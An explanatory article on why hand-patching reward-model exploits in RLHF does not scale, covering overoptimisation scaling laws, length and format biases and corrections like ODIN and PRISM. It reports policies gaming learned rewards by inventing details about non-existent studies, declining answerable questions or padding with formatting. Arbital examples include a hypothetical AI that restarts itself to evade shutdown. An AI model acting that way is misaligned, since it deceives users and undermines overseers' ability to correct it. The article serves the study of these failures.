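# Why fixing reward-model exploits by hand does not scale, and what can be done instead

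## How a learned reward is trained, and how a policy comes to exploit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models for qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to give any output a numerical score. Training then adjusts the language model, known as the policy, so that its outputs score higher. The reward model replaces people at this stage because the policy produces far more outputs than people could judge.

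A reward model only approximates the judgements it is trained on, and training often reveals exploits. These are kinds of output that the reward model scores highly although they are bad by the intended standard. Developers can respond to an exploit with a patch, a correction aimed at that one fault, such as a penalty, a rule or a few added training examples. They can also make broader changes to training. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one. Adversarial training searches for inputs that a model gets wrong and adds them, correctly labelled, to its training data. Iterated RLHF repeatedly collects new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and retrains the reward model. How well any of these methods can work depends on where exploits come from, and that depends on how a reward model learns to score outputs.

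### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They drew summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, and paid labellers to choose the better of two. They then took a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on up to 64,000 of these choices.

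The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores together much harder than it would have pushed them apart had the labeller chosen A.

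The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, expresses the same relation by defining the difference as the log odds that a labeller prefers one output to the other. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a more general version that divides the difference by a noise scale. With a noise scale of 2, the probability for the pair above is 0.62 instead of 0.73, because less consistent labellers choose the higher-scoring output less reliably.

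Reward models are usually judged by how often they agree with human labellers, and they can do very well on this measure. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main reward models had no news articles in its training comparisons, but on news articles it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). Targeted tests still found faults. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The smaller model usually scored a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, although the posts came from a forum where nobody was asking for advice.

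### The policy's objective

The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. For each prompt it writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the usual choice. The score from the reward model is the proxy reward. The full reward for output y to prompt x also contains a penalty:

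R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the current policy, π₀ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model, which measures in nats how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. At a divergence of 1 nat, a typical output of the policy is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing the proxy. Some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

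The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation pressure towards high proxy reward.

A second way of optimising, best-of-n, does not train the policy. It draws n outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It is convenient for experiments because its KL divergence from the starting model can be calculated from n alone. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats (strictly, at most that), so 1,000 draws correspond to about 5.9 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

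### Why maximising finds the errors

The comparisons used to train a reward model come mostly from the starting model and other early sources. As the policy changes, its outputs become out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples the reward model was trained on. Labellers never compared outputs like these, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps.

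Selection adds to the trouble even where the reward model is about equally accurate everywhere. Let the proxy score of an output be its true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score s, the average true quality is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, outputs that score 3 have an average true quality of 1.5, because selecting for high scores favours overrated outputs as well as good ones. Gao and colleagues conclude from the formula that, under these assumptions, true quality still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly, so errors of this kind can waste optimisation but cannot make the policy worse. When quality does fall, they attribute it mainly to extrapolation outside the training distribution. Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure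 once it becomes a target. Selection on noise is usually called regressional Goodhart, and the failure of extrapolation is called extremal Goodhart.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to work through. A model can give three outputs to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Let the spurious score be 0 for the two common outputs and 1 for the rare one. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the worst output has the highest. Yet a tester who drew pairs of different outputs from the starting model would find that the reward ranks about 92% of them correctly, because the rare output seldom turns up. Applying the formula for the best policy gives these results:

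| Penalty weight β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the rare output | Mean proxy reward | Mean true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation pressure mostly moves probability from the mediocre output to the good one, and quality rises. Stronger pressure moves probability to the exploit, and true quality falls while proxy reward keeps rising. This stage is called overoptimisation. Because proxy reward rises throughout, the training signal does not show when overoptimisation begins.

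Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of policies against an early reward model, using different penalty weights, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimised policy used one template for every post. It described somebody who "stubbornly postponees" something, added a string of question marks and a complaint about negative effects, and ended with "pls halp". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists other common signs, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

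### The gold-reward experiment

Mapping this rise and fall in detail would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score, the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and measured the gold reward at every stage. Most later experiments on overoptimisation use some version of this design.

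The researchers expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gold reward, set to zero for the starting model, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement from optimisation, after the loss to noise, and b measures how quickly the proxy fails as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The second curve cannot hold very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

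Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b), and gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) with a height of b exp(a/b − 1), and gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

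In an illustrative case with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. Going on to 60,000 draws takes 400 times as much computation and lowers the gold reward to 0.66. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and falls to 0.67 by 64 nats. If a better reward model lowers b by a tenth, to 0.18, the peak moves out to 35 nats and rises to 1.07. Because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location, a modest gain in robustness moves the peak much further out, though it does not remove it.

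The second curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits this curve to results from methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant and b fell as the models grew, so by the formulas above, the peak comes later and is higher.

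More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

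Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size made little difference to overoptimisation. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. They also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

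KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to make the same progress. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then added penalties of various weights. A penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence was the same as without it. In effect, the penalty stopped the run early. They cautioned that the result could be sensitive to their training settings, and PPO already implicitly limits how fast the policy changes.

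In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used a small KL penalty to train policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families against proxy reward models from the same families. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but gold reward had plateaued, with hardly any drop from its peak.

In the same experiment, the two proxies were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 79.8%, and neither checked facts, but they had different faults. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail. Policies trained against it invented particulars about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions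 unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict either outcome, and a patch written for one of these reward models would not have worked for the other.

### How far a simulated gold reward stands for people

Experimenters generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the rise and fall with human labellers, so it is not an artefact of the simulation. But the position of the peak depends on the labels, and simulated labels can contain too little noise.

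*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on learning from feedback, offers the best direct comparison. It trained policies on preferences from human crowdworkers, from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their labels flipped at random, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. The single prompt agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another human did. With the human labels and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation went on. With the single prompt they kept rising, and a researcher relying on it would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was far better than PPO, which the human results contradicted. The difference lay in consistency, with the prompt scoring 0.1 and the humans 0.35 on a measure of how much labels vary. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments overoptimised even though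 the gold model's labels had no noise. Still, finding no overoptimisation with a consistent simulated judge is weak evidence that there would be none with human labels.

A gold model may also share faults with the proxy, because both are language models trained on similar text. An exploit that both score highly will look like a real improvement. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by averaging the scores of two gold models and comparing the result with the judgments of models from an unrelated family. The judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs, and the two gold models agreed with each other on 91%. Such checks reduce the risk, but the judges are also language models and could share the same faults.

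Gao and colleagues' experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. Its largest omission, which they acknowledge, is the gap between those labels and what people actually want, as when a labeller prefers an answer that only looks correct. In the simulation, the gold score is right by definition. With human labellers, a policy can exploit both the reward model's errors in predicting the labels and the labellers' own mistakes, so a gold-reward experiment is likely to understate how much there is to exploit.

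## What fixing an exploit by hand involves, and what happened in documented cases

Fixing an exploit by hand starts when someone notices that a policy's outputs have become strange. They then have to work out which feature earns the undeserved reward, write a correction, retrain, and check the outputs again. Researchers have described two faults in detail, a bias towards long answers and a bias towards formatting such as bold text and lists, and their attempts to fix them give an idea of how much work each step takes.

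### One round of patching

An exploit can't be detected from the proxy reward, and a language model used as a judge may have the same flaw as the reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that were identical except that one contained bold text. It chose the bold version 89.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. People therefore still have to read outputs. To check one correction for length bias, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had eight students rate 90 samples each.

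Diagnosing an exploit means separating the suspected feature from the features that usually accompany it. Zhang and colleagues collected responses that contained a pattern, such as a list or an emoji, and removed only the pattern. For each pattern, they made 200 pairs of original and edited responses. A reward model with no bias would score the original higher in about half the pairs. The test is easy to run, but someone has to suspect the pattern before building the pairs.

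The correction can take several forms. A penalty lowers the reward in proportion to something measurable, such as the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in which language models write). A filter removes certain outputs from the policy's training data, or certain comparisons from the reward model's. Added counterexamples are new comparisons in which the output with the suspect feature loses. An invariance condition in the reward model's training pushes it towards scores that do not depend on the feature.

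Retraining mostly takes computation, but someone must also choose how strong the correction should be, which often requires training several versions. Chen and colleagues ran large sweeps over training settings and evaluated three checkpoints from each run, because exploitation makes it hard to tell which checkpoint is best. The final inspection has to cover more than the feature that prompted the patch, since a correction can make something else worse.

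### Length bias and its successive corrections

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three sets of comparisons: open-ended questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels derived from upvotes (Stack), and conversations with machine-generated preferences (RLCD). Outputs grew longer in all three. To see how much of the gain in proxy reward came from length, they grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared scores within each band. This left 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

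They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for producing outputs close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models.

Singhal and colleagues then tried four ways to stop the growth. They tripled the weight of the KL penalty, rescaled rewards by their running mean and spread, added a length penalty, and replaced outputs above a length limit with others from the same batch. The table gives the average output length in tokens. "Failed" means reward did not rise during training.

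| Training run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaled reward | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 |
| Long outputs omitted | 127 | failed | failed |

Some corrections removed most of the growth in length on WebGPT, but every run that trained successfully still ended with longer outputs than the starting model. The corrected policies won 41% to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, which may overstate the loss of quality because the simulated judges may favour length. The failed runs are more informative, because if a policy can't raise its reward once length is blocked, the reward model was rewarding little besides length.

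This pointed to the reward model, so Singhal and colleagues also changed its training data. Balancing the comparisons, so that the preferred answer was the shorter one as often as the longer one, removed the correlation between score and length on WebGPT, but it also cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the same treatment lowered accuracy from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding counterexamples, pairs in which a randomly chosen preferred response served as the losing answer, worked better. It kept accuracy level or raised it slightly on all three datasets and roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT, from 0.72 to 0.35, though a good part of the bias remained.

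Chen and colleagues returned to the length penalty a few months later. They pointed out that its right size depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy changes. They therefore treated the size as a constant to be tuned, and separately tried capping the reward so that extreme scores added nothing extra. Both measures helped at some settings, but a tight cap hindered learning, and the researchers found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

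Their own method, ODIN, changes the reward model. Its final layer produces two numbers, a quality score q and a length score l, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum. With L for the number of tokens and ρ for correlation across a batch, a second loss is

|ρ(q, L)| − ρ(l, L).

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when q is uncorrelated with length and l is perfectly correlated with it. A third loss pushes the two sets of final-layer weights to be orthogonal, so that the scores draw on different features. After training, the developers discard l and use only q to reward the policy. The idea is that l captures whatever length explains in the labels, so that q does not have to include it.

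ODIN reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, as it was designed to do, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. It had a much smaller effect on accuracy in the cases that matter most, where people had preferred the shorter answer. The ordinary reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 39.3% of these cases and the corrected one in 45.4%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

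These results are compatible because the correlation is calculated across answers to many different prompts, while each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and the corrected model in about 73%. Most of the excess preference for length therefore remained after the correction, even though the correction's own metric indicated that it had been removed.

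The student raters preferred policies trained with ODIN to policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty at all three matched output lengths, and their preference was stronger for longer outputs.

### Format bias

While researchers were working on length, reward models were also favouring particular kinds of formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested several widely used preference models with their matched pairs. One of them, FsfairX, favoured bold text in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%, but emojis in only 15%. Other researchers had already fine-tuned FsfairX on extra data to correct several known biases, which did not include formatting. The resulting model, OffsetBias, favoured bold text less often (77.5%) but lists more often (84%). Checking only the biases that the fine-tuning was meant to correct would have missed these changes.

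Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a dataset of GPT-4-labelled comparisons, then added a few pairs that ranked the formatted copy of an answer above the plain one. Without the added pairs, the reward model favoured bold text in 57.5% of test pairs and lists in 51%. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, these figures rose to 88% for bold text and 77.5% for lists. Even at 0.14%, the figure for lists rose to 71.5%.

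The added examples were deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary data would usually contain some examples that counter the bias. Even so, a filter that misses one biased pair in a hundred could leave enough of them to affect the reward model.

The bias then spread to the policies. With the same number of queries to the reward model, policies trained on their own fresh outputs used bold text and lists more than policies trained on a single fixed batch. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, and a policy that keeps generating new outputs has more chances to be rewarded for it. Even with the reward model trained without any formatted examples, a policy that already tended to use bold text and lists used them more after training.

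### PRISM and the list of shortcuts

Correcting biases one at a time risks side effects like the one seen in OffsetBias. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) propose PRISM, a method that corrects several biases at once. They call a feature such as length or flattery a shortcut if it correlates with human preference in the training data but isn't what people want. In their theory, transformations such as making an answer longer or changing its tone should leave the reward unchanged. Averaging over all such transformations is impractical, so in practice PRISM measures each shortcut with a separate feature extractor.

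For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, PRISM computes a similarity

K = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−‖Φⱼ(A) − Φⱼ(B)‖² / ωⱼ²),

where Φⱼ is the measurement of shortcut j, ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls off, and the weights αⱼ add up to one. K is 1 if the answers match on every listed shortcut and close to 0 if they differ greatly on all of them. The training loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ ρ(r, Φⱼ)²,

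where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The λ₁ term demands a wider gap in score between answers that match on the shortcuts, since something else must explain why people preferred one of them. The λ₂ term penalises any correlation, across a batch, between the reward and a listed shortcut.

The similarity term has a mild effect because Ye and colleagues never set either weight above 0.1. At that value, the loss for a fully matched pair with a score difference of 1 rises from 0.31 to 0.34, and the push to widen that difference grows by about 7%.

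Both terms in the loss correct only for listed shortcuts, because a shortcut that nobody has listed has no Φⱼ. A program can count characters and measure the variety of vocabulary, but for sycophancy Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response from 0 to 10, so any mistakes in those ratings carry over into the correction. They also extracted ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which a reward model is at least partly supposed to reward.

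The gains were modest. PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 87.0 for the best earlier correction in the comparison. On RM-Bench, which contains stylistic cues that a reward model can exploit, it scored 71.0 against 70.1 for the strongest competitor, though some competitors were trained on different data. The rewards PRISM assigned on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but it was right on only 46.9% of the benchmark's hardest comparisons, while another model of the same size reached 53.0%. As with ODIN, removing a correlation was not enough to make the model choose correctly.

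### Patches to written rules

A reward model's faults are hard to find partly because nobody can read its criteria. A game's written rules should be easier to patch. *EURISKO* (1983), by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, describes a program that designed fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. Players had a budget of a trillion credits, and more than a hundred pages of rules covered armour, weapons, fuel and crew. Eurisko altered designs, simulated battles between them, and drew general design rules from the results.

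Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could stay in the battle while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could restart. Smaller oddities in the rules also helped. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, and the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

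The organisers patched the rules by banning repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless, and by slowing a manoeuvre in which damaged warships swapped places with fuel tenders at the rear. Lenat reports that these changes nullified most of the first fleet's unusual features, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its old designs were now illegal, but most of its general lessons still held, including a preference for solutions just short of an extreme. In a companion paper, Lenat writes that the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet down.

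Lenat gives no count of loopholes before and after, so the comparison is his impression. He also went through the program's results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory. The case still shows how rules interact, because each patch changed the value of designs that the rule-makers had not been considering, even though they had a year between tournaments to think.

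In June 2026, Liu, Mou and colleagues automated a similar contest in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They simulated 72 institutions, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. One language model, the policy, wrote strategies in plain language, and a second model turned each strategy into actions and scored the outcome. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch for it and added the patch to the policy's instructions. Strategies that violated a patch earned no reward.

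The researchers continued this for 100 rounds in five of the environments based on real rules. The patches had some effect, as scores mostly peaked early and then declined, and in four of the five environments no strategy passed in the last round. But new loopholes kept accumulating, with totals ranging from 12 in the simulation of basketball salary rules to 65 in the one for airline tickets. Liu and colleagues found that many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. In the environments for drug patents and credit cards, later strategies used the old mechanism with wording adapted to the patches. Multiplying every penalty in the scoring rules by 20 delayed the first loophole, but the policy still found most of the historical ones.

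This setting differs from a reward model in ways that limit the comparison. The score came from written rules and a fixed simulator, so no neural network could misjudge unfamiliar outputs. The policy could read every patch, whereas in RLHF a patch reaches the policy only as a change in reward. Most importantly, the patches added conditions without changing the scoring itself. Retraining a reward model on counterexamples does change the scoring, and might remove the incentive along with the exploit. The training also gave more reward to strategies that beat the previous best, which encouraged the search for new loopholes. The finding applies best to penalties and filters placed around an unchanged reward model, which can also block one form of an exploit without removing the mechanism behind it.

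### When a patch works

Zhang and colleagues' repair of format bias is the clearest success. They used ODIN's two-score design but replaced the token count with a count of bold words or list items. The share of matched pairs in which their reward model favoured bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the share in which it favoured lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, where the ideal is 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench changed by about one point or less in chat and safety, and rose from 71.4% to 72.8% on difficult chat and from 85.1% to 89.7% on reasoning.

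Bold text is rare, so many training batches contained almost none and the correlation was unstable. An early version of the correction for bold text lowered chat accuracy from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the formatted examples together, and skipping the correction in batches without any, raised it back to 98.0%. Deleting all comparisons with formatted responses also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy fell in all four categories.

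The repair worked because the researchers knew which feature to correct, could count it exactly, and could change it without changing what the answer said. Length meets only the first two conditions, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. Sycophancy is also well known, but measuring it takes judgement, which can be wrong. The invented studies and laws that Wang and colleagues found in their policies' answers are even harder to correct, because a penalty on specific details would also penalize true ones, and telling true details from false ones requires checking the facts.

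## Why hand-made fixes fall behind as optimisation grows

The repairs to length and format bias dealt with known faults in policies of a particular strength. A stronger policy, or the same policy after longer training, may produce exploits that nobody had seen when the developers wrote their patches. Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, has two articles arguing that this will keep happening.

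### The argument against patching

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that searches for the option that scores best by some criterion. If that option, X, is bad and the developers add a penalty that covers it, the system moves to the best option the penalty doesn't cover. Whatever made X score well probably makes similar options score well too, so the new choice is often a slight variation on X.

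In the article's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The developers penalise that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans to invent a new one. They penalise forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans to pay humans to do it. Each patch seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to have new options. By the time it plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

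Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives two reasons why a difficulty might keep coming back. The first is that some behaviour is useful for almost any goal. If developers penalise a system for deleting its shutdown function, it can write another function that restarts it afterwards, because staying switched off would interfere with nearly anything it was built to do. The second is that the intended behaviour can be complicated while each attempt to specify it is simple, so the best option under the specification is rarely a good one. The reward-model exploits described so far are of the second kind. Bold text and invented studies aren't useful for goals in general, but they earn reward because the reward model is a simplified copy of what people want.

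The same article compares patching with an episode in early AI research. A burglar alarm suggests a burglary, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers using formal logic needed a special rule for this exception, then more rules for more exceptions, without end. Causal models later represented the whole situation compactly, and the exceptions followed from the model. On this view, a growing list of special cases is a sign that the method lacks some of the problem's structure. A problem that resists patching may still have a solution, but the solution will probably need a different representation.

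In a comment on Arbital's article about unblocked strategies, one reader replies that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because such a design looks doomed. Developers have since done something close to this by training policies with length penalties and reward caps. Their situation is milder than the one Arbital describes, though, because they can still retrain the policy whenever they like.

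### Whether the premises hold for reward models

Arbital's argument applies only when a system searches for high scores, the domain is too rich for anyone to list the alternatives, and there is no exact criterion for success. The happiness story also depends on the system's options continuing to grow after each patch. These conditions hold to different degrees in RLHF.

Reinforcement learning searches for high scores by making small changes to the policy. When a patch lowers the score of one exploit, training most reinforces outputs that the policy already produces occasionally and the reward model still overrates. Many of these will be variants of the old exploit. Best-of-n instead selects the highest-scoring output left in the sample, which resembles the blocked one only if the reward model's errors cluster. The errors did seem to cluster in Liu and colleagues' simulated institutions, since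 later strategies often kept the mechanism of a patched one.

As for richness, nobody can list the possible answers to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a rule against playing in the centre has no loophole, because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent to it. But a patch does not have to list strings if it can detect a feature they share. Every answer with bold text contains the same few formatting marks, so a correction that detects those marks covers all such answers. Flattery can take any number of forms, so the premise holds for flattery but not for bold text.

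The lack of an exact criterion is the premise that fits RLHF best. Chess is too complicated for people to identify the winning moves, yet chess programs don't need endless patches, because the rules define a win exactly. Developers use a reward model when they have no exact definition of success.

There is less evidence that a stronger policy can reach more exploits. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a simulated running robot that developed a cartwheeling gait under better optimisation. The gait beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The paper also cites experiments in which true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. However, Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to overoptimisation. They compared only two small policies, so the result is weak evidence about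 how successive generations of models differ.

### How many patches would be enough

A simple illustration shows what follows if the number of exploits does grow. Suppose a policy can reach n independent exploits. Each offers a gain in proxy reward drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small gains are common and large ones rare. On average, the largest gain exceeds the second largest by 1, the second exceeds the third by 1/2, the third exceeds the fourth by 1/3, and so on. Adding up all n gaps gives the expected size of the largest gain, which is the harmonic number

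H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Patching the k largest exploits removes the first k gaps, so the expected largest remaining gain is H(n) − H(k).

| Exploits patched, largest first | Largest remaining gain, n = 1,000 | Largest remaining gain, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 12.09 |
| 10 | 4.56 | 9.16 |
| 24 | 3.71 | 8.31 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 6.90 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.60 |
| 10,000 | – | 2.30 |

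When a policy can reach 1,000 exploits, its largest gain is 7.49 before any patching, and the first ten patches remove well over a third of that. If a stronger policy can then reach 100,000 exploits, it can still gain 8.31 after 24 patches, more than the weaker policy could gain with none. It takes 56 patches to bring the stronger policy's largest gain below 7.49.

Except when k is very small, H(n) − H(k) is close to the natural logarithm of n/k, so the remaining gain depends almost entirely on the proportion of exploits that the developers have patched. The remaining gain is 2.30 with 100 patches for 1,000 exploits, and also with 10,000 patches for 100,000 exploits. To keep it constant, the number of patches has to grow in proportion to the number of exploits. Much the same is true for other distributions, although with heavy-tailed gains the stronger policy would gain even more from the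 additional exploits it can find.

The illustration makes the developers' task look easier than it is by assuming that they always find the largest exploit first, that every patch works completely, and that no patch creates a new exploit. But it also makes the task look harder by treating exploits as independent, and this assumption matters a great deal.

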